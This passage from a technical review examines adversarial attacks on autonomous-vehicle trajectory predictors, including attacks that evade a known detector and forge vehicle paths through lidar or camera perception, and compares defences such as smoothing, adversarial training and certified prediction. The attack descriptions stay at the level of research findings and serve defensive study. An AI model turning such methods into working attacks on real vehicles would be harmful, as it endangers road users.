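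No published study appears to have varied the limits and measured the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, which is what researchers would need to do to establish whether tighter limits make detection harder. Zhang and colleagues varied the deviation bound but measured only how strong the attack remained. Jiao and colleagues compared detectors without varying the limits. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues compared attacks under different limits but didn't run a detector.

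Whether plausible attacks are harder to detect could depend on which limit researchers tighten. A deviation bound of 0.2 m at 2 Hz still permits a zigzag with an acceleration of 4 × 0.2 / 0.5² = 3.2 m/s² if the other limits allow it, so a path with a small deviation could have a high acceleration variance. Limiting how often a car may switch between speeding up and braking would probably hide an attack from the 2022 detector better than tightening the deviation bound.

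The comparison should also account for the attack's strength, because an attack that escapes detection but barely changes the forecast does little harm. In the single-forecast attacks on Apolloscape, the ADE rose by 239% with a bound of 1 m and by 86% with a bound of 0.2 m. Suppose a detector caught 88% of the stronger attacks, and the attacks it missed were of average strength. The undetected harm would then average 0.12 × 239 = 29 percentage points per attempted attack. The weaker attack would do more undetected harm only if the detector caught fewer than 1 − 29/86 = 66% of attempts. Tighter limits could make an attack harder to detect and still reduce the total harm.

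A fair experiment would also refit the detector for each set of limits. A detector fitted to jerky attacks may miss smooth ones only because its training data included none. If refitting restored the detection rate, the smooth attacks would not be hard to detect in themselves.

### An attacker who knows the detector

The detection rates above come from attacks designed only to mislead a predictor. An attacker who knows how the detector works can try to evade it as well. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten proposed detectors for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and defeated all of them by changing the attack's objective to account for the detector. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought typical of adversarial examples were mostly specific to particular attacks.

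The frequent changes in acceleration that Zhang and colleagues found in 2022 may be such a property. They assumed that the attacker knew about their defences and could calculate gradients through the smoothing step, but they don't describe requiring the attack to keep the variance of acceleration below the detector's threshold. Their attack already shrinks each perturbation until it meets every limit, so the variance threshold would be easy to add as another limit.

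Avoiding the alarm would still weaken the attack. The car that alternates between +3 and −3 m/s² has an acceleration variance of 9. If the alarm threshold is 2.25, the attacker must halve each acceleration to reach it. For a simple predictor that extrapolates from recent speed, this also halves the added forecast error. A detector that the attacker knows about therefore acts as an extra limit on the attack but doesn't stop it. To halve the accelerations again, the developer would have to cut the threshold to a quarter of its value, which would flag many more ordinary cars.

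The image results may not carry over fully to driving, because a short history window gives the attacker far fewer values to adjust than an image does. This may make it hard to mislead a predictor and avoid a good detector at the same time. But the detectors of Jiao and colleagues depend on a neural network trained for trajectory prediction, and an attacker might be able to mislead that network in the same way as a predictor. Fan and colleagues already train their attack against a discriminator, which is a kind of detector.

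Florian Tramèr gives a more general reason for caution in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), which proves that a detector that reliably handles perturbations up to a distance ε could be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε/2. The proof concerns classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts.

Suppose a detector never raises an alarm for an original path, and that for every altered path within 1 m of the original, either the detector raises an alarm or the forecast is still accurate. If an attacker shifts a path by up to 0.5 m, the AV can search all paths within 0.5 m of the one it observes for a path that causes no alarm, and use the forecast for that path. At least one such path exists, because the original is among them. Any path the search finds is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 m from the original and causes no alarm,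 so its forecast must be accurate.

The search would be far too slow for a moving car, but it shows that perfect detection within 1 m implies accurate prediction within 0.5 m. Detection is therefore not an easy substitute for building a robust predictor. When Tramèr applied this test to 13 published detectors of adversarial images, the claims for 11 of them would have implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Catching 88% of a fixed set of attacks is a much weaker result, which the theorem doesn't contradict.

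### Paths forged at the sensors

In the attacks discussed so far, the attacking vehicle drives the adversarial trajectory. An attacker can also make the AV's perception place a vehicle where it isn't, so that the tracker records a path nobody drove. This path doesn't have to be drivable, but the false positions have to form a consistent movement, because trackers combine detections over time and can suppress a sudden error in a single frame.

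Yu, Han and colleagues present an attack of this kind, called OMP-Attack, in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*. Objects placed near a parked car disturb the AV's lidar-based perception, so the parked car's estimated position and heading change over several frames. The AV may then forecast that the parked car will pull out. In tests on 50 nuScenes scenes, the collision rate averaged 53% over four time steps, compared with 26% for an earlier method that disturbed only the latest frame.

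Yu and colleagues suggest that their attack may be hard for filters to detect because the predicted trajectories are smooth and resemble normal driving. But a filter on the AV's input would check the car's estimated past positions, not the predictions. Many predictors produce smooth trajectories even from jagged input, so a smooth prediction doesn't show that the forged history would pass a filter.

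In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a fixed pattern on a vehicle's surface to mislead camera-based perception. As the AV passes, its viewing angle changes and its estimate of the patterned vehicle's position drifts. In the main tests, the estimate shifted by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m over three consecutive frames. In simulation, this false movement caused hard braking in 55% of scenes with one combination of tracker, predictor and planner, and in 62% with another.

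A physics check would probably not detect this drift. If the frames are half a second apart, as in the nuScenes annotations, the shift implies an extra sideways acceleration of (0.52 − 2 × 0.29 + 0.12) / 0.5² = 0.24 m/s², which is less than in an ordinary lane change.

The attack also works better when the shift grows gradually. In one set of tests, Ju and colleagues removed the requirement that the shift grow steadily from frame to frame. The final shift fell only from 0.68 to 0.51 m, but the share of scenes with hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one combination of modules and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the other. A forged path is therefore more effective when it is plausible, because movement that is inconsistent over time has less effect on the later modules.

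The AV's sensors may give conflicting readings for a forged path, a weakness that driven paths don't have. A pattern on the car's surface doesn't change the car's shape, so lidar should still measure its position correctly when the camera-based estimate is wrong. In the lidar attack, a camera could show that the car is still parked.

Even a second camera model might expose the pattern. When Ju and colleagues tested patterns designed for one perception model on another, the final shift was at most 0.13 m, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 m on the intended model. Two models would therefore give different estimates of where the car was going. The difference might be no larger than ordinary camera error in any one frame, so the AV would have to check whether it grew steadily over time. An attacker who knew both models could try to design a pattern that worked on both.

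Other checks use the physics of the sensor. A lidar's laser can't pass through a solid car, so laser points that appear behind one can reveal that it isn't real. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports that one such check, CARLO, cut the success rate of lidar spoofing from about 80% to 5.5%. The fake vehicles in that study were created by false laser signals. In OMP-Attack, the car and the objects near it are real and block the laser as they should, so the same check would probably find nothing wrong.

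Ju and colleagues name sensor fusion and checks of temporal and physical consistency as possible defences, but note that earlier attacks have misled systems that combine sensors. These defences also require suitable hardware. For example, an AV that relies only on cameras has no lidar measurements to compare with its camera data.

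## Whether plausible attacks are harder to mitigate

An AV can withstand an adversarial trajectory without detecting it. Developers can change the predictor, its training or its input so that the same trajectory causes a smaller error. Plausible attacks are harder to counter with some of these defences but not with all of them, because each defence relies on a different assumption about the attack:

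| Defence | How it works | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Averages neighbouring positions before the forecast | It depends on rapid changes of movement |
| Data augmentation | Adds random perturbations to the training data | It resembles random perturbations |
| Adversarial training | Adds attacks to the training data | It resembles the attacks used in training |
| Map input | Gives the predictor the road layout as well | The attacker can't alter the map |
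| Randomized smoothing | Averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of the path | It works only for a precise path |
| Certified prediction | Calculates how far the forecast can shift | It stays within a stated distance of the original path |

Most of these defences also raise the error in ordinary traffic. Since attacks are rare, a small increase in ordinary error can matter more than a large improvement under attack.

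### Smoothing and data augmentation

Zhang and colleagues smoothed each trajectory by averaging every position with its two neighbours:

s′(t) = [s(t−1) + s(t) + s(t+1)] / 3

For data augmentation, they added random perturbations to half of the training trajectories, within the same limits as the attack. In all their tests, the attacker knew the defence and took it into account. The results below are averages over three predictors and six error measures on Apolloscape.

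| Defence | Error under attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing every trajectory, predictor not retrained | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only trajectories flagged by the detector | −12% | +6% |
| Augmentation and smoothing, predictor retrained | −26% | +11% |

Smoothing every trajectory hurt prediction because the predictor had learned from unsmoothed data. Smoothing only flagged trajectories avoided most of this harm. The figures are consistent with the detector's performance. It caught 88% of attacks (0.88 × 13 = 11%) and falsely flagged 27% of ordinary trajectories (0.27 × 28 = 8%).

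Even the best combination of defences left most of the attack's effect. The attack had raised ADE to 3.39 times its normal value, and the average reduction of 26% would still leave it at 2.5 times normal. In the false lane change, retraining with these defences reduced the average leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 m and the required braking from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still hard braking.

Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation worked well for Trajectron++, where it cut the error under attack by 24%, while smoothing worked well for FQA, which depends mainly on the last two positions. The earlier example of a simple predictor shows why smoothing helps such a model. The attack moved the last position 0.2 m forward and the one before it 0.2 m back, which added 0.4 m to the apparent distance travelled. Smoothing can't change the last position, because the next one doesn't exist yet, but it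 returns the second-to-last position to its original place ((0 − 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0 m), so the added distance falls to 0.2 m.

An attacker who knows the formula can recover part of the loss by also moving the third-to-last position 0.2 m back. The smoothed second-to-last position is then 0.07 m behind the original, and the added distance rises to 0.27 m.

### A jerky attack and a smooth one

How much of a deviation remains after smoothing depends on how quickly it changes. If a deviation swings back and forth in a sine wave that repeats every P positions, the formula multiplies its size by

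[1 + 2 cos(360°/P)] / 3

| Deviation repeats every | Duration at 2 Hz | Share left after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 1 s | 33%, on the opposite side |
| 4 positions | 2 s | 33% |
| 6 positions | 3 s | 67% |
| 12 positions | 6 s | 91% |

A constant offset or a steady drift passes through unchanged. The formula therefore removes most of a zigzag but little of a gradual movement.

The fake braking and hidden lane change attacks from the 2022 study illustrate the difference. In both, Zhang and colleagues attacked GRIP++ for three seconds with a bound of 1 m, then tested augmentation and smoothing in training. In the fake braking scene, the forecast path was at one point only half its normal length, and the AV's planner selected a lower speed. Smoothing worked here because it reduced the fluctuations in the other car's speed.

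The average rightward error doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 m in the hidden lane change, which delayed the AV's warning by 2.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the defence's failure to the path being smooth and natural for most of the attack.

The hidden lane change may be more dangerous than the fake braking, even though its forecast error was smaller (1.22 m compared with 2.99 m). An AV that misses a real lane change may drive into the other car, whereas braking for no reason risks a collision from behind. A stronger filter wouldn't solve the problem, because real lane changes are also gradual sideways movements, and any filter that removed the attack would also remove their early signs.

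Two scenes can't establish a general rule, and these two differ in more than smoothness because one attack fakes a manoeuvre along the road and the other hides a sideways one. Zhang and colleagues also give no error figures for either scene after the defence was applied.

### The same defences against two kinds of attack

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) later provided broader evidence in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*. They tested several defences on nuScenes, first against an attack that limits only how far each position may move, then against the attack of Zhang and colleagues, which also limits speed, acceleration and jerk. The table gives AgentFormer's ADE in metres, with a bound of 1 m for both attacks. RobustTraj is Cao, Xu and colleagues' own version of adversarial training.

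| Defence | No attack | Attack with distance limit only | Attack with physical limits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.13 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| Smoothing flagged trajectories | 2.03 | 7.59 | 3.29 |
| Basic adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 3.52 |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

Augmentation and smoothing cut the prediction error by 23% when the attack had only a distance limit, but the error rose by 3% when the attack also had physical limits, which made it more realistic. Across three predictors and distance limits of 0.5 and 1 m, the defence reduced the error from the less realistic attack by 18% to 23%, while its effect on the error from the more realistic attack ranged from a 12% reduction to a 4% increase.

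Part of the reason is that the defence made AgentFormer less accurate even without an attack. The error an attack adds is the error under attack minus the error without one. The defence reduced this added error by 33% for the less realistic attack and by 11% for the more realistic one. For the more realistic attack, the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed this reduction.

This is the clearest evidence that plausible attacks are harder to mitigate by smoothing, but they aren't more harmful overall. With the defence in place, the realistic attack left an error of 3.44 m, about half the 6.62 m left by the other attack. A developer who tested a defence only on unrealistic attacks would overestimate both its benefit on the road and the danger from attacks.

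### Training on attacks

RobustTraj worked well against both attacks. Adversarial training treats the attack and the predictor as opponents. If θ stands for the predictor's adjustable parameters, C for the permitted perturbations and L for the error, training looks for

min over θ of [ max over δ in C of L(x + δ) ]

At each step of adversarial training, the attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes the current predictor fail, and training then adjusts the predictor's parameters θ to reduce that error. Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because it takes a lot of computation and may protect only against attacks with the same goal as those used in training.

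The basic version also raised AgentFormer's error by 38% when there was no attack. Cao, Xu and colleagues think one reason is that a predictor may learn to ignore a history window that has become unreliable. They demonstrated the effect with a network that completes images of handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. After training with adversarial noise, the network produced the same digit regardless of its input.

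RobustTraj makes four changes to basic adversarial training:

- AgentFormer produces several futures by drawing random numbers, which makes the attack's gradient noisy. RobustTraj replaces them with their average when it searches for δ.
- Each training step also includes the unaltered trajectory.
- A penalty discourages the predictor from representing the altered and unaltered trajectories very differently internally.
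- The training data include extra trajectories from a bicycle model, which a real car could drive.

When the attack was limited only by a maximum deviation of 0.5 m, RobustTraj reduced the ADE under attack from 5.09 to 2.73 m, or 46%, and raised the error without an attack by 3%. In simulation, it also avoided all ten collisions that the attack had caused with the ordinary predictor. However, Cao, Xu and colleagues present these ten scenes as cases in which the ordinary predictor led to a crash, so it is unclear whether RobustTraj would cause new collisions in other scenes.

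Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, used Argoverse 1 to test how well adversarial training transfers between attacks that push the forecast sideways and attacks that push it along the road. Ordinary adversarial training on attacks along the road cut the forecast error under those attacks from 3.59 to 1.64 m, while training on sideways attacks cut it only to 3.01 m. Some protection transferred, but the concern that adversarial training may protect mainly against the attack goals used in training is justified.

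Their own method, SSAT, also trains the predictor to recognise the car's direction and its time gap to the vehicle ahead while under attack. SSAT reduced the error by 26% to 73% across three datasets and three types of attack. After training on sideways attacks, it reduced the error under attacks along the road from 3.78 to 2.52 m, a larger reduction than ordinary adversarial training achieved.

Without an attack, SSAT increased the ADE by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. The tests used only a distance limit of 1 m, so they don't show whether SSAT works equally well on drivable attacks.

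### Do plausible examples make better training data?

Plausible attacks might also help the defender as training data. A predictor trained on paths that no car can drive may learn to handle input it will never receive and get worse at predicting real traffic. Cao, Xiao and colleagues tested this with AgentFormer on nuScenes. They trained one copy on the dataset-bounded attack and another on their own control-based attack, then ran both attacks on each copy. The miss rate is the share of forecasts that miss the vehicle's actual path by more than a set distance.

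| Training | Miss rate without attack | ADE, dataset-bounded attack | ADE, control-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.2% | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
| On dataset-bounded attacks | 37.8% | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
| On control-based attacks | 35.1% | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

The control-based attack added 1.56 m to the ordinary predictor's error. Training on control-based attacks removed 0.85 m of this, or 54%, and training on dataset-bounded attacks removed 0.58 m, or 37%. Cao, Xiao and colleagues call the predictor trained on dataset-bounded attacks "much worse", but the two trained predictors differ by only 0.27 m.

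Against the dataset-bounded attack, the copy trained on control-based attacks did better than the copy trained on the dataset-bounded attack itself, so familiarity with the attack can't explain its advantage. But both copies did worse than the predictor with no special training, and they also missed more often when there was no attack. For this predictor, training on plausible attacks was less harmful than training on dataset-bounded ones, but it wasn't clearly beneficial overall.

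Realism may not explain the difference either. The control-based attack was also much stronger, so the predictor trained on harder examples. Only about one in ten dataset-bounded paths broke the curvature limit, so most of the training examples may have been drivable.

RobustTraj is evidence that training attacks need not be realistic. Training on attacks with only a distance limit reduced the predictor's error under the attack with physical limits from 3.34 to 2.21 m. Basic adversarial training under the same distance limit failed, so how the predictor learned from the attacks mattered more than whether a car could drive the attack trajectories.

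Drivable examples did improve accuracy in ordinary traffic. When Cao, Xiao and colleagues added drivable trajectories that weren't designed to mislead the predictor, AgentFormer's ADE without an attack fell from 1.83 to 1.69 m. RobustTraj added such trajectories, with a bound of 0.5 m, to the training of a smaller version of AgentFormer. The ADE without an attack fell from 2.23 to 2.14 m, but the ADE under attack hardly changed, from 3.71 to 3.69 m.

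### Information the driver can't change

A map gives the predictor information that doesn't depend on how the attacking vehicle moves. If a car wobbles on a road with no exit, a predictor with a map is less likely to forecast a turn. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding a map to Trajectron++ lowered its ADE by 22% without an attack and by 31% under attack. They conclude that the map made the forecast less sensitive to the altered positions.

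The map made forecasts more accurate in general but gave little or no such extra protection against a drivable attack. Under the control-based attack of Cao, Xiao and colleagues, the ADE was 11% lower with a map than without one for both AgentFormer and Trajectron++, compared with 17% and 10% lower, respectively, when there was no attack. A map also can't rule out a false lane change, because the neighbouring lane is a legal place to drive.

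*Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks on the map that a predictor receives. These attacks require different access from driving a car near the AV, but they mean that a defence based on the map can't assume the map is correct.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing doesn't try to make the path smoother. It adds random noise to the observed path many times, makes a forecast for each noisy copy and averages the results:

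g(x) = (1/N) · [f(x + ε₁) + … + f(x + ε_N)]

Here f is the original predictor, g the smoothed one, and each ε is a fresh sample of noise. If an attack works only for a precise set of positions, it will fail on most noisy copies.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested two versions of this defence with N = 20. One adds noise to the positions, and the other adds it to the car's acceleration and curvature and then recomputes the path, so the noisy copies look more like driving. All the attacks were drivable. The table shows selected results at the lowest noise level, which is a standard deviation of 0.25 m in position or a roughly equivalent amount in acceleration and curvature. Each cell gives the ADE in metres before and after smoothing.

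| Dataset and predictor | Type of noise | No attack | Bound of 0.25 m | Bound of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounD, Trajectron++ | Controls, also in training | 0.116 → 0.376 | 4.989 → 0.487 | 6.335 → 1.104 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | Controls, not retrained | 0.116 → 0.533 | 4.989 → 2.822 | 6.335 → 4.880 |
| rounD, ADAPT | Controls, not retrained | 0.537 → 0.494 | 0.655 → 0.541 | 0.747 → 0.569 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | Positions, not retrained | 0.473 → 0.471 | 0.663 → 0.637 | 2.057 → 2.020 |
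| L-GAP, ADAPT | Controls, not retrained | 1.169 → 1.164 | 1.867 → 1.509 | 2.952 → 1.428 |

Smoothing produced the largest improvement for Trajectron++ on rounD, where it cut the error under the smallest attack by 90% but more than tripled the error without an attack. It added 0.26 m to the error on ordinary trajectories and removed 4.50 m from the error on adversarial ones, so it would lower the average error only if more than about 5% of trajectories were adversarial. For ADAPT, smoothing improved the forecasts under attack without reducing accuracy on ordinary trajectories. On L-GAP, it halved ADAPT's error under the largest attack but hardly helped Trajectron++.

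Training with noise accounts for much of the improvement on rounD. Without retraining, the same type and level of noise reduced the error from 4.989 m to only 2.822 m. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues don't report results for a predictor that was trained with noise but made a single forecast from the unaltered input, so it is unknown how much averaging helped the retrained version. With four times as much control noise and no retraining, the error under the same attack rose to 10.604 m.

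These gains may depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues call the attack white-box but don't state whether it targeted the original predictor or the smoothed one. One result suggests that it targeted the original. When they added strong position noise to ADAPT's input on L-GAP, the error was 6.576 m without an attack and 5.716 m under the largest attack. An effective attack on the smoothed predictor should have raised the error. The attack may instead have targeted the smoothed predictor, with the random noise disrupting the search.

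An attacker who knew about the smoothing could average the gradient over N noisy copies and search for a path that misleads most of them, which would take about N times as much computation per step. The results show that randomized smoothing can counter drivable attacks, but until someone tests such an attack, they don't show that it can withstand an attacker who prepares for it.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

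Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a stronger one. A certified predictor has a mathematical limit on how much any permitted perturbation can change its forecast, but developers have to define the permitted perturbations before they can calculate that limit. Although a deviation bound is a poor measure of stealth, it works well here because it defines the set exactly, while "normal driving" has no agreed formula.

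Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, developed such a guarantee for forecasts of pedestrians. Their predictor adds noise with standard deviation σ to the history window, as in randomized smoothing, but takes the median of each forecast coordinate instead of the average. Let q_p be the value below which a share p of the noisy forecasts falls. If the total perturbation r has size at most R, the median forecast m obeys

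q_Φ(−R/σ)(x) ≤ m(x + r) ≤ q_Φ(R/σ)(x)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The formula works because an attack can move the centre of the noise distribution by at most R. The distributions before and after the attack therefore overlap, and the median forecast after the attack can't be an extreme value among the original forecasts. For R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original forecasts. More noise narrows this range but makes the forecasts less accurate.

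Bahari and colleagues used R = 0.1 m and 100 noisy copies, and removed some of the noise before each forecast with a Wiener filter, a standard method in signal processing. At the lowest noise level, the FDE was 1% to 6% higher than with the original predictors. A forecast took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, which could be fast enough for real-time use. The 2025 version of *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* replaces the Wiener filter with a diffusion model, so its speed and accuracy may differ.

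The guaranteed limits were wide. In one set of results, the smoothed version of the predictor EqMotion had an FDE of 1.14 m, but the guaranteed upper limit on FDE under a perturbation within the radius averaged 2.07 m. The predicted path collided with another pedestrian in 10.6% of cases, while the guaranteed region around it contained another pedestrian in 57%. A vehicle that avoided the whole region would often stop or slow down unnecessarily.

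The radius is also much smaller than the bounds used in attacks. It applies to the combined shift of all nine positions in the history window. If an attack shifts each position by the same distance d, the combined shift is √9 × d = 3d, so a radius of 0.1 m covers only 3.3 cm per position. To cover every path within 1 m at each position, the radius would have to be 3 m. With the percentiles from the example above, that would require noise with a standard deviation of 6 m, which would hide almost everything about how a pedestrian is moving.

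The limits are also estimates unless the developer adds a statistical safety margin, because they come from 100 random samples. When a predictor returns several possible futures, Bahari and colleagues certify the one closest to what actually happened, which an AV can't identify in advance.

Within its radius, a guarantee covers smooth and jerky paths equally, so an attacker gains nothing by driving plausibly. But it also covers zigzags that no car could drive, which can make the limits wider than necessary. A radius measured in changes to acceleration and curvature would avoid this. The median formula would still apply if the noise were added to these controls, as in one version that Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested. They didn't calculate a guarantee, and left open whether existing theory would give limits tight enough to be useful.
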